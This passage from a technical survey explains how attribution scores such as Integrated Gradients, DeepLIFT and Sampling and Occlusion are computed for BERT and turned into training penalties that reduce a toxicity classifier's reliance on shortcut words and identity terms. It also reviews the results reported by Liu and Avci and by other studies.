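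The Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input in min(a, b). For such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. BERT's attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Neither rule was designed for this, so software that applies DeepLIFT to BERT needs another rule or an approximation.

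### Attention scaled by its gradient

In each layer of BERT, a token's new representation is partly a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1. A large weight may seem to mark an important word, but the information it lets through may have no effect on the label. Bose and colleagues therefore multiply the weight αᵢ by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

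φᵢ = αᵢ × ∂F/∂αᵢ.

This score comes from *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, who removed attention weights in order of importance until a model's decision changed. For most models, they had to remove less of the total attention when they ranked the weights by gradient or by this score than when they ranked them by size alone. The difference was often about 0.25 of the total or more.

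In the example, suppose each text has two words, each with an attention weight of 0.5. The shortcut word and the hateful word each have a value of 2, and neutral words have a value of 0. The weighted sum is 1 with one of the two words and 2 with both, so capping it at 1 gives min(1, s + c). When both words are present, a small change in either weight leaves the capped sum at 1, so each word scores 0.5 × 0 = 0.

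Computing the score takes little compute, because one forward and one backward pass cover every word. But BERT has many sets of attention weights, and the researcher has to choose which to use. In later layers, the position of "football" also holds information from the words around it, so the score for that position doesn't reflect that word alone.

### Sampling and Occlusion

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) to measure a word's importance apart from its immediate context. SOC repeats occlusion in many versions of the text:

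1. Take a window of N words around the word being scored.
2. Use a language model to generate K alternative sets of words for that window.
3. For each alternative, run the classifier once with the word in place and once with padding instead, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the K differences.

If xₖ is the text with the k-th set of sampled words, the score is

φᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [F(xₖ) − F(xₖ with word i replaced by padding)].

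Jin and colleagues used 10 neighbouring words and 20 samples. Suppose 15 of the 20 samples contain no hateful word. In those, removing "football" changes the output from 1 to 0, and in the other five it changes nothing. The average change is 15/20 = 0.75, which is the word's score. SOC can therefore detect the shortcut even in a post that contains a hateful word, where plain occlusion would give "football" a score of 0.

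This works only if the insult is inside the window, because SOC leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the insult is 30 words away, "football" still scores 0. The sampled contexts also depend on the language model, which Jin and colleagues trained on the same data as the classifier. If "football" mostly occurs next to insults in that data, the model may keep generating insults, which lowers the score.

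Jin and colleagues tested SOC by comparing its scores with the coefficients of a linear model whose only input is which words occur. For a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was 0.63 with SOC, 0.22 with plain occlusion and 0.51 with GradSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients. On a task of identifying relations between people and organisations, the correlations were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.30, in the same order. The coefficients describe how words relate to labels across a whole corpus, so this test favours scores that average over contexts and doesn't directly show how BERT uses each word.

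The table gives the shortcut word's score in the example and the computation each method needs. When the shortcut word is alone, s + c is exactly 1, where the output stops rising, so the gradient-based scores depend on whether the software uses the gradient from just below or just above that point.

| Method | Score with the hateful word present | Score with the shortcut word alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
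| Gradient | 0 | 0 or 1 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 or 1 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Scaled attention | 0 | 0 or 1 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | One extra forward pass per scored word |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 1 | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 1 | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
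| SOC | Share of samples without a hateful word | Share of samples without a hateful word | Two forward passes per sample for each scored word, plus the sampling |

A penalty needs scores only for the chosen words, so occlusion can be cheap when a post contains just one or two of them.

### Choosing a baseline for text

A black picture is an obvious baseline for an image, but it's less clear how to represent the absence of a word in a language model's input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no information and has an output near zero. For text they used all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any real word. They argue that these work because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. That argument predates BERT, whose embeddings come mainly from pretraining, so it may not apply to BERT. Bose and colleagues nevertheless used all-zero embeddings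 for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four baselines for RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token that stands for a hidden word in pretraining, the padding token, and the average of all the embeddings. All four leave the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged, so those tokens get no score. The paper also describes a sequential version of Integrated Gradients, in which the baseline replaces only the word being scored. By completeness, this word's score must equal the change in output from masking it, so the method is equivalent to occlusion with a mask token. In the example, it would bring the score of "football" back to 0.

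Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by deciding what to measure differences against. For an identity term such as "women", the reference could be another group's name. A score of zero would then mean that swapping the groups makes no difference, but the model could still use the mention of a protected group.

A baseline can also be so unlike normal text that the model's output for it means little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers scores faithful only if they predict what happens after a given kind of change to the input and the model encountered that kind of change in training. By this standard, a mask token is a reasonable choice for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. Decoder models such as Llama and Gemma, which predict each token from the ones before it, usually aren't trained to do this.

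Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered text is to Gemma-2b, a small decoder model from Google. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original texts. After the model was fine-tuned on film-review sentences, at most 2.3% of texts were abnormal when the researchers deleted important words, replaced them with a mask or unknown-word token, or blocked attention to them. For a version tuned to follow written instructions across many tasks, the figure was between 20% and almost 100%. Occlusion therefore looks safer for a fine-tuned classifier than for an instruction-tuned model. But fine-tuning may also have made the model less sensitive to strange text, so the low percentages don't guarantee that its outputs for such text are meaningful.

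### Comparisons on fine-tuned and instruction-tuned models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also compared the scores themselves. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and had a second language model (the editing model) fill the gaps with text meant to reverse the label. If the label didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest of their three editing models. Lower is better, because a better score should find the decisive words sooner.

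| Score | Fine-tuned, short reviews | Fine-tuned, long reviews | Fine-tuned, news topics | Instruction-tuned, short reviews | Instruction-tuned, long reviews | Instruction-tuned, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
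| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On film reviews, occlusion and the gradient's length did best for the fine-tuned model, while Integrated Gradients was no better than random on the short reviews. But Integrated Gradients used only five integration steps, which may well be too few. For the instruction-tuned model, the differences were smaller, and no score consistently beat random on news topics.

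The good result for gradients is consistent with the example. A trained classifier's gradients are rarely exactly zero, and even tiny ones can rank the words correctly. A penalty, however, depends on the size of the score, so a tiny score gives it little to reduce.

Studies of larger decoder models also disagree about which method is best. *GrAInS* (2025) found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, for both text-only models and models that also handle images. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with input times gradient on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how much less likely the correct next word became. Across two tasks per model, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps was clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons,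 practically equal in five and better in one, possibly because its blends of zeros and real embeddings don't resemble any text the models have processed. The tasks were translation and predicting the last word of a passage, so the results may not apply to classifiers.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that an earlier test of attribution methods could favour those that gave high scores to many words. The test removed words at random, with high-scoring words more likely to stay, and measured how much the model's output changed. Methods that scored many words highly had an advantage because more of the text remained. In one comparison, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat Integrated Gradients, which kept 18.

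Huang and Chan tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and made every method keep the same expected number of words. When they kept the high-scoring words, the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all beat random scores on average, by similar amounts. When they removed those words, random scores beat all four methods on short film reviews with both models. Scoring words is difficult partly because a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. In a review with the phrase "very little positive", several methods picked out "positive" and could miss the words that reversed its meaning.

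Results also depend on how many words carry the relevant information. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested the same version of Llama and found that gradient and attention scores were much less faithful on long film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients picked out explicit names of targeted groups in a hate-speech dataset, and that masking the highest-scoring words greatly reduced accuracy. But the method focused on a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed less obvious words that mattered in context. This suggests that Integrated Gradients is better suited to finding an identity term than to finding a shortcut spread over many words.

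A more basic problem with using these comparisons to choose a score for a penalty is that they mostly measure the effect of changing the text at hand. In the example, deleting "football" has no effect, so a method that gives the word a score of zero would be correct by that measure, even though the model flags every harmless post about football. A more relevant test would score the word in posts that also contain an insult, then check whether the scores predict the model's output when the insult is removed.

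Bose and colleagues compared three of the scores more directly by using each in the same penalty on BERT. Without a penalty, the average macro-F1 on other corpora was 57.3. When they chose the penalised words during training, it was 58.7 with scaled attention, 58.9 with Integrated Gradients and 58.4 with DeepLIFT. With a fixed list of identity terms, it was 58.8, 57.6 and 57.6 respectively. These differences are small given how much repeated runs varied. Scaled attention did about as well as the other two, although it gives the shortcut word a zero in the example. Either saturation matters less in real classifiers than in the example, or the gains don't depend much on what the score measures.

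## Turning the score into a training penalty

An attribution score usually describes a model that has finished training. A penalty makes the score part of what training minimises. In the form that Liu and Avci used, the total loss is

L = L_class + λ Σᵢ (φᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where L_class is the classification loss, the sum runs over the chosen words in the text, φᵢ is a word's attribution score, tᵢ is its target and λ is the penalty strength. Bose and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues used the same form with every target set to zero. Words that are not on the list add nothing to the penalty.

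### One training step

With the penalty in place, each step of fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled posts. Bose and colleagues used 8 at a time, Kennedy and colleagues 32.
2. Run the posts through the model and compute the classification loss.
3. Find the chosen words in the batch and compute their attribution scores under the model's current parameters.
4. Square each score's distance from its target, add up the squares, multiply by λ and add the result to the classification loss.
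5. Compute how the total changes with each parameter, and move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

If the batch contains none of the chosen words, the penalty is zero and the step is ordinary fine-tuning.

A linear classifier with logit w·s + u·c illustrates the update. Here s is 1 if the post contains "football", c is 1 if it contains an insult, and the weights start at w = 2 and u = 1. A post labelled hateful contains both, so the logit is 3 and the probability of the correct label is 0.95. The classification loss is already low, and its derivative with respect to each weight is about −0.05, so on its own it would raise both weights slightly. The score of "football" is w = 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 and its derivative with respect to w is also 0.4. The total derivative for w is therefore 0.35. At a learning rate of 0.1, w falls from 2 to 1.965, while u rises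 from 1 to 1.005.

After many such steps, the model is less confident in its classification of the post, and the classification loss pushes harder on u. If w were 0 and u still 1, the probability would be 0.73 and the push on u would be 0.27, more than five times as strong as before. The penalty is supposed to redirect the model towards the insult in this way. But the classification loss pushes equally on every other word in the post, and nothing in the penalty favours the insult over "commentator".

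In a linear model, the penalty is just weight decay on the chosen words. Weight decay is a standard technique that adds the squared size of all the parameters to the loss, which pulls them towards zero. If the logit is a sum of word weights, then occlusion, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give a word that is present its own weight as a score, provided the baseline is a text without words. Over the whole training set, the penalty is

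λ Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the weight of chosen word j and nⱼ is the number of posts that contain it. The pull is therefore stronger on common words, and a very large λ has the same effect as deleting the words from the data. A linear model also uses the same weight in every text, so a score of zero in training guarantees that the word has no effect in new text either.

This guarantee does not hold for BERT. The only parameters specific to "football" are those in its embedding, and the word's score depends on the rest of the post.

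### Derivatives of derivatives

Ordinary training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter θ. A gradient-based score already contains a derivative, because it measures how the output F changes with a word's embedding x. For input times gradient with a target of zero, and with x held fixed, the penalty's derivative is

∂(φ²)/∂θ = 2φ × x · ∂²F/∂x∂θ.

The last factor is a second derivative. It measures how much the model's sensitivity to the word would change if the parameter changed.

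Software can compute this with two backward passes. The first finds the gradients with respect to the embeddings. The second goes back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, so the computer has to keep the intermediate results of both in memory. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory that training needs. With Integrated Gradients, the software has to repeat this for every blend of the baseline and the text.

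The network also needs useful second derivatives. BERT's activation function is smooth, but many networks use max(0, u), whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at u = 0, where it is undefined. In such a network the penalty can still shrink weights, but its derivative doesn't reflect which units a change in the weights would switch on or off. Occlusion and SOC avoid these problems because they subtract one output from another, so training on their scores needs only first derivatives.

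Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance between the word's embedding and the baseline. Embeddings are parameters, so training could lower the score by moving the embedding towards the baseline. Liu and Avci prevented the penalty from doing this directly by treating the interpolated embeddings, which are blends of the baseline and the text, as constants when differentiating the penalty. Bose and colleagues did the same with BERT.

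Liu and Avci give two reasons. The first is that second derivatives for the whole embedding matrix are slow to compute. The second is that differentiating through the blending would break the axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies. The second reason is harder to accept, because completeness, one of those axioms, holds for the scores of any given model, however it was trained. A better argument may be that an embedding equal to the baseline would erase the word, including whatever the model needs to process it in context.

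The embeddings still change, because the classification loss updates them as the layers above adapt to the penalty. Without the penalty, most of the nearest neighbours of "gay" in Liu and Avci's model were swear words. With it, the nearest was the padding token, a meaningless filler, even though the penalty itself never updated the word's embedding.

### Penalising masked gradients

An earlier form of the penalty does without a baseline. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient itself:

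L = L_class + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σθ².

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to label k for example n. The mask Aₙd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best, probably because a penalty on them still acts on posts that the model classifies confidently, where a penalty on probabilities almost vanishes. With two labels and a probability p for one of them, the sum of the log probabilities changes with the logit at a rate of 1 − 2p, whereas the probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the sizes of these rates are 0.98 and 0.01. However, the log penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, so it has no effect on a post when the model gives both labels equal probability.

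Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant features but did not constrain those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to removing features, because annotators can make mistakes in the masks that mark features as irrelevant. Each example has its own mask, so a word can be irrelevant in one post and relevant in another.

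Their clearest result is on images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of a grey patch in one corner revealed the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Ordinary training gave 55% test accuracy. Penalising reliance on the patch raised this to about 96%, the same level the network reached on digits without patches.

They had no list of irrelevant words for text. Instead, they trained a small network to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, penalised the words with the largest gradients, then trained again and repeated the process. The influential words changed each time and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. A model penalised for relying on some words can evidently use many others instead.

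To apply this penalty to BERT, Ghitu and colleagues took the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of the listed words and added its size to the loss. They point out that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes around one point. Replacing "football" with another word jumps to a different embedding, where the output can differ even if the gradient at "football" is zero.

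One of their remedies randomly swaps listed words for other listed words and penalises the largest gradients it finds. Another searches for the swaps that make the gradient largest. In their test on film reviews with a planted cue, random swaps gave 74.0% accuracy on the group where the model did worst, about halfway between the plain gradient penalty and the search. In their digit experiments, accuracy with the plain penalty hardly depended on how many training images had masks, but it fell quickly when they changed the amount of weight decay. The weight-decay term may therefore explain part of the earlier digit result.

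### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues avoided second derivatives by penalising a score computed during the forward pass. The score comes from contextual decomposition, which splits every value h in the network into a part β that comes from the chosen words and a remainder γ.

A linear layer applies its weights to both parts separately. For an activation function σ, the original version measures the effect of β with and without the other words and takes the average. Leaving out constant terms, which the full formula handles separately, Jin and colleagues give this as

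β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)].

When the network multiplies two values, the products that involve only the chosen words and constants go into β, and the rest go into γ. The score is the value of β after the last layer.

Rieger and colleagues penalised the absolute difference |β − t| between the score β and a target t. Their method needs only one ordinary backward pass and slightly more memory than normal training. It can also score groups of features, so a developer can penalise individual features without penalising their combinations. In one test, each digit had its own colour in training and a different one at test time. Penalising single pixels, which show colour but not shape, raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while a gradient penalty left it at 0.2%.

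For their text experiment, they planted cues in short film reviews and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order. The table gives accuracy on reviews where the cue no longer matched the sentiment.

| Planted cue | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "The" in one class, "a" in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
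| "She" in positive reviews, "he" in negative ones | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The pronouns occurred in only about 2% of the training reviews, so the last row covers only test reviews that contain them. The gains are much larger than the variation between runs. But Rieger and colleagues knew the complete list of cues because they had planted them. They also don't report results for a model trained on clean reviews or for deleting the cue words, so it's unclear how much of the damage remained after the penalty or whether the penalty worked better than deletion.

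### A word that matters only in context

These experiments penalised features that ought to have no effect at all. An identity term such as "women" is different, because it matters only in context. Let s be 1 if a post contains "women" and c be 1 if it contains "I hate". Leaving out a constant, let the logit be

F = s(w + v·c).

The number w is what "women" contributes on its own, and v is what it adds when "I hate" is present. A good classifier would have w near zero and a large v.

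When "women" (s) and "I hate" (c) are both present, Integrated Gradients raises s and c together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way, the gradient for s is w + vα, so the score for "women" is the average, w + v/2. When "women" occurs without "I hate", c stays at 0 and the score is w. Both scores are zero only if w and v are both zero. A penalty strong enough to force both scores to zero would remove the shortcut, but the model would then ignore "women" even in "I hate women".

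At moderate strengths, the classification loss keeps v above zero, and training can reduce the penalty by making w negative. Suppose v = 4 and half of the posts with "women" also contain "I hate". The penalty is then smallest at w = −1, where the two scores are 1 and −1, and the word "women" on its own counts as evidence that a post is harmless.

SOC behaves differently because it replaces the surrounding words with samples. If a share p of the sampled contexts contains "I hate", the score is w + v·p in both kinds of post. The score is zero when w = −v·p, however large v is. With v = 4 and p = 0.1, a zero score means w = −0.4, so "women" alone lowers the logit by 0.4 and "I hate women" raises it by 3.6.

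| Score for "women" | With "I hate" | Without "I hate" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, input times gradient | w + v | w |
| Integrated Gradients | w + v/2 | w |
| SOC, with "I hate" inside the window | w + v·p | w + v·p |
| Contextual decomposition | w | w |

Kennedy and colleagues argue that penalising SOC scores does not stop a model from using the context of identity terms. The example supports this claim only under certain conditions. If the source corpus is full of attacks on women, p could be 0.5, and w would have to fall to −2. If "I hate" is outside the window, which Kennedy and colleagues set to five words in training, the score is w + v again.

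They also drew only five samples for each score, compared with 20 when they analysed finished models. Sampling noise adds to a squared penalty. With K independent samples, its average value is

(w + v·p)² + v²p(1 − p)/K.

The second term remains when w = −v·p, so it still shrinks v. With five samples and p = 0.2, this term is 0.032v². For the even mix of posts above, the smallest possible penalty with Integrated Gradients is 0.0625v². SOC therefore penalises context less than Integrated Gradients does, but with so few samples it still penalises it.

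Kennedy and colleagues' results only partly fit the argument. On posts from Gab, F1 was 69.5 with SOC and 64.1 with plain occlusion at the same penalty strength. If occlusion had stopped the model from recognising attacks on groups, its recall should have been lower, but recall was about the same for both methods, and occlusion's lower F1 came from lower precision.

Contextual decomposition does best in the example. It excludes the product v·s·c from the score of "women" because the product involves another word, so driving the score to zero sets w to zero and leaves v unchanged. In real networks, as Jin and colleagues point out, the score still varies with context because the formula for activation functions includes γ.

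### Squared, absolute and ranking losses

A squared penalty pulls harder on larger scores. Suppose the classification loss pushes the weight of "football" upwards with a constant force of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the squared penalty pulls back with a force of 0.2w. The two forces balance at w = 0.25, so the model keeps some of the shortcut. An absolute penalty, λ|φ|, pulls with a force of 0.1 however large the weight is, and so reduces it to zero. But if the classification loss pushed with a force of 0.15, the weight would keep growing until that force dropped to 0.1. Absolute penalties therefore tend to eliminate weak shortcuts and leave strong ones, while squared penalties shrink both.

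A ranking loss ignores the size of the scores and asks only that relevant words score at least as high as irrelevant ones. For each relevant word with score r, it adds

(min(r/m − 1, 0))²,

where m is the highest score of any irrelevant word. If an insult scores 0.3 and "football" 0.4, the loss is 0.0625. Once the insult reaches 0.4 the loss is zero, although "football" still scores 0.4. This tolerance is useful when annotators have marked some words wrongly, but it makes the loss a poor tool for removing a shortcut. It also requires someone to mark the relevant words.

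*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared these losses on BigBird, a relative of BERT that can handle long texts. The target was 1 for words that people had marked as justifying the label (rationales) and 0 for the rest, so the comparison did not test a short list of spurious words. The table gives results with input times gradient as the score. The first three columns are accuracies for a sentiment model trained on short film reviews, and the last is the macro-F1 of an inference model on a new dataset.

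| Loss on the scores | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Long film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Squared | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Absolute | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Huber | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.0 |
| Ranking | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |

The absolute loss was best on sentiment and the ranking loss on inference, but each figure is an average of only three runs, and some varied widely. Comparing the Huber loss with the squared loss helps to judge the noise. The Huber loss is half the squared loss for errors below a threshold and grows linearly above it. Joshi, Chan and colleagues set the threshold at 1, and their scores lie between 0 and 1, so their Huber loss was always half the squared loss. Yet the two differ by 1.8 points on long film reviews. With attention weights as the score, the squared, absolute and ranking losses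 were within about one point of each other on the sentiment datasets. The choice of loss probably matters less than the first table column for any one score might suggest.

### Zero and non-zero targets

A target of zero suits words that should have no effect. Liu and Avci used it for identity terms, but when they had little training data they also set a target of 1 for toxic words such as "moron". Because their scores are attributions of a probability, completeness limits the sum of the scores in a comment to at most 1. Two toxic words in the same comment can't both reach their target unless other words have negative scores, so the target of 1 mainly serves to push the scores of toxic words up.

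No fixed target score is right for "women". In the example, a good classifier with w = 0 would give the word an Integrated Gradients score of v/2 when "I hate" is present and 0 when it isn't. A developer could get closer to this by penalising the word only in posts labelled harmless. If those posts don't contain "I hate", the penalty is w², which doesn't depend on v. Ross and colleagues' masks would allow this because they are specific to each example.

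Sometimes it may even help to raise a feature's score. Rieger and colleagues trained a small network on records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. It wrongly labelled as high-risk 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Hiding race from the network lowered this rate to 44%. Training the network to give race *more* importance lowered the rate to 39%, perhaps because the network could then interpret other features, such as age, differently for each group.

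### Training time

Liu and Avci's small network trained in 1 minute without the penalty. With the penalty computed by Integrated Gradients, training took 30 minutes at 50 integration steps and 6 minutes at 10, so each step added roughly half a minute.

For BERT, the table gives the time for one pass through the training data. Bose and colleagues measured their times on HatEval, and Kennedy and colleagues measured theirs on posts from Gab, so only the ratios are comparable between the two studies.

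| Penalised score | Source | Without penalty | With penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | Bose and colleagues | 1 min 25 s | 1 min 39 s | 1.2 |
| DeepLIFT | Bose and colleagues | 1 min 25 s | 4 min 4 s | 2.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Bose and colleagues | 1 min 25 s | 9 min 37 s | 6.8 |
| Occlusion | Kennedy and colleagues | 5 min 1 s | 12 min 36 s | 2.5 |
| SOC | Kennedy and colleagues | 5 min 1 s | 19 min 38 s | 3.9 |

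SOC increased memory use by only 7%, which is consistent with it needing no second derivatives. The ratios for Bose and colleagues may include the time their method spends choosing words, and they were higher on the other two corpora. On Dynamic, Integrated Gradients took 59 minutes per pass, 15 times as long as plain fine-tuning. Six passes therefore take about six hours instead of 23 minutes, and developers have to repeat them for every penalty strength they consider.

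## Penalising a list of words fixed in advance

The simplest way to choose which words to penalise is to write a list before training and keep it fixed. Liu and Avci did this with a small network in 2019, and Kennedy and colleagues did it with BERT a year later. Both groups listed identity terms, because classifiers kept flagging harmless sentences that contained them.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described the problem in a classifier of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Just under 10% of the comments were toxic, meaning rude enough to be "likely to make you leave a discussion". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so about six in ten comments containing it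 were toxic.

### The template test

Comments held out from the same data have the same skew, so testing on them reveals little of this problem. Dixon and colleagues therefore built a test set of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by putting identity terms into harmless templates such as "I am ___" and toxic ones such as "I hate all ___". Every term occurs in the same templates, so any difference in results between terms comes from the model.

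They summed up these differences in a measure that can be called the false-positive gap:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the model flags, and FPRₜ is the same share for sentences with term t. Suppose there are two terms, and a model flags 80% of the harmless sentences with "gay" and none of those with "straight". The overall rate is 40%, so the gap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The false-negative gap does the same for toxic sentences that the model misses. Both are sums over terms, so they can't be compared between studies with different lists.

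A bad model can have a gap of zero, for example by flagging every text or none. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Liu and Avci's experiment on Wikipedia comments

Liu and Avci used the same Wikipedia data, with 95,692 comments for training, 32,128 for tuning and 31,866 for testing. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which slides filters spanning two to four words over the text. It started from random word embeddings, so everything it learned about "gay" came from these comments. A pretrained model such as BERT has already processed the word in many other texts, so the results may not carry over to such models.

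They penalised the Integrated Gradients score of each identity term for the toxic label, with a target of zero. To set the penalty strength, they raised it tenfold at a time and kept the value with the best F1 on the tuning data, which was a million. They compared the penalty with two other remedies:

- **Reweighting:** mistakes on comments with an identity term count ten times as much in the classification loss.
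- **Token replacement:** one special token replaces every identity term, so the network can't tell them apart.

They also tried taking a finished classifier and training it with the penalty for two more passes through the data. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
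| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Reweighting | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Token replacement | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added late | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. The average attribution score of "gay" on the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

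Reweighting instead raised the score of "gay" to 0.353 and the score of "homosexual" from 0.085 to 0.388. This makes sense if many of the comments with these words were toxic, since giving those comments more weight also strengthens the link between the words and the label.

Token replacement has gaps of exactly zero because the network receives the same input whichever group a template names, but its F1 was much lower. Liu and Avci suggest that merging the terms discards useful information, and *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) also reports that removing spurious features can lower accuracy. Lost information doesn't fully explain the results, however. Replacement raised the error rate by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments, although it left the text of comments without such terms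 unchanged. Something else may have gone wrong in that training run.

The penalty raised F1 by 0.024 on all comments but by only 0.005 on those with identity terms. If it worked by correcting how the model treats identity terms, F1 should have risen most on the comments that contain them. Liu and Avci say that the penalty makes the model more robust, but it may also have reduced overfitting in general.

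It's also hard to tell how stable the F1 gain is. Liu and Avci report only a "maximum variance" of 0.012 over the five runs, and they don't define it. If they mean the largest deviation from the average, the gain is twice that. If they mean statistical variance, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.11, far more than the gain. The fall in the false-positive gap is larger than the variation between runs under either interpretation.

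On real comments with identity terms, the improvement was small. False positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, and missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. This doesn't refute the template result, since the test comments are as skewed as the training data, but the evidence for a large benefit comes from artificial sentences.

### How far to trust the templates

Liu and Avci acknowledge that templates may contain their writers' biases. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the wording matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments and reworded five of the toxicity templates in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for example by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". Rewording lowered the false-positive gap from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised the false-negative gap from 1.22 to 2.77.

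One template, which combines a name, an adjective and an identity term, supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects how the model handles that template. For the other original templates, the false-positive gap ranged from 1.96 to 19.2.

Different wording probably wouldn't have reversed Liu and Avci's main result, because rewording changed the false-positive gap by a quarter, whereas their penalty removed more than 99% of it. Their AUC result is less certain, since an ordinary network in Dixon and colleagues' study already had a template AUC of 0.952, exactly what Liu and Avci reached with the penalty. The two groups may have used different versions of the templates, but the comparison suggests that a different network can affect the AUC as much as the penalty does.

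Dixon and colleagues instead added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. This raised their AUC to 0.960 and cut the false-positive gap by 29%. The penalty reduced the gap far more and needed no new text. But it acts directly on the words that the templates vary, so this is the test on which it should do best.

Real comments would make a more convincing test. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released a large set of online comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity. Neither Liu and Avci nor Kennedy and colleagues used this dataset.

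### Raising the scores of toxic words

Liu and Avci tested the target of 1 for toxic words by training on small parts of the data. One percent of the training set is about 960 comments, only about 90 of them toxic, so a network has little chance to learn which words matter.

With 5% of the data, the average score of "moron" was 0.002 after ordinary training and 0.462 with the penalty. With 1%, the penalty raised the score from about zero to 0.044, far short of the target. The penalty clearly improved accuracy at both sizes, but the advantage shrank with more data, as networks trained without the penalty learned the same words.

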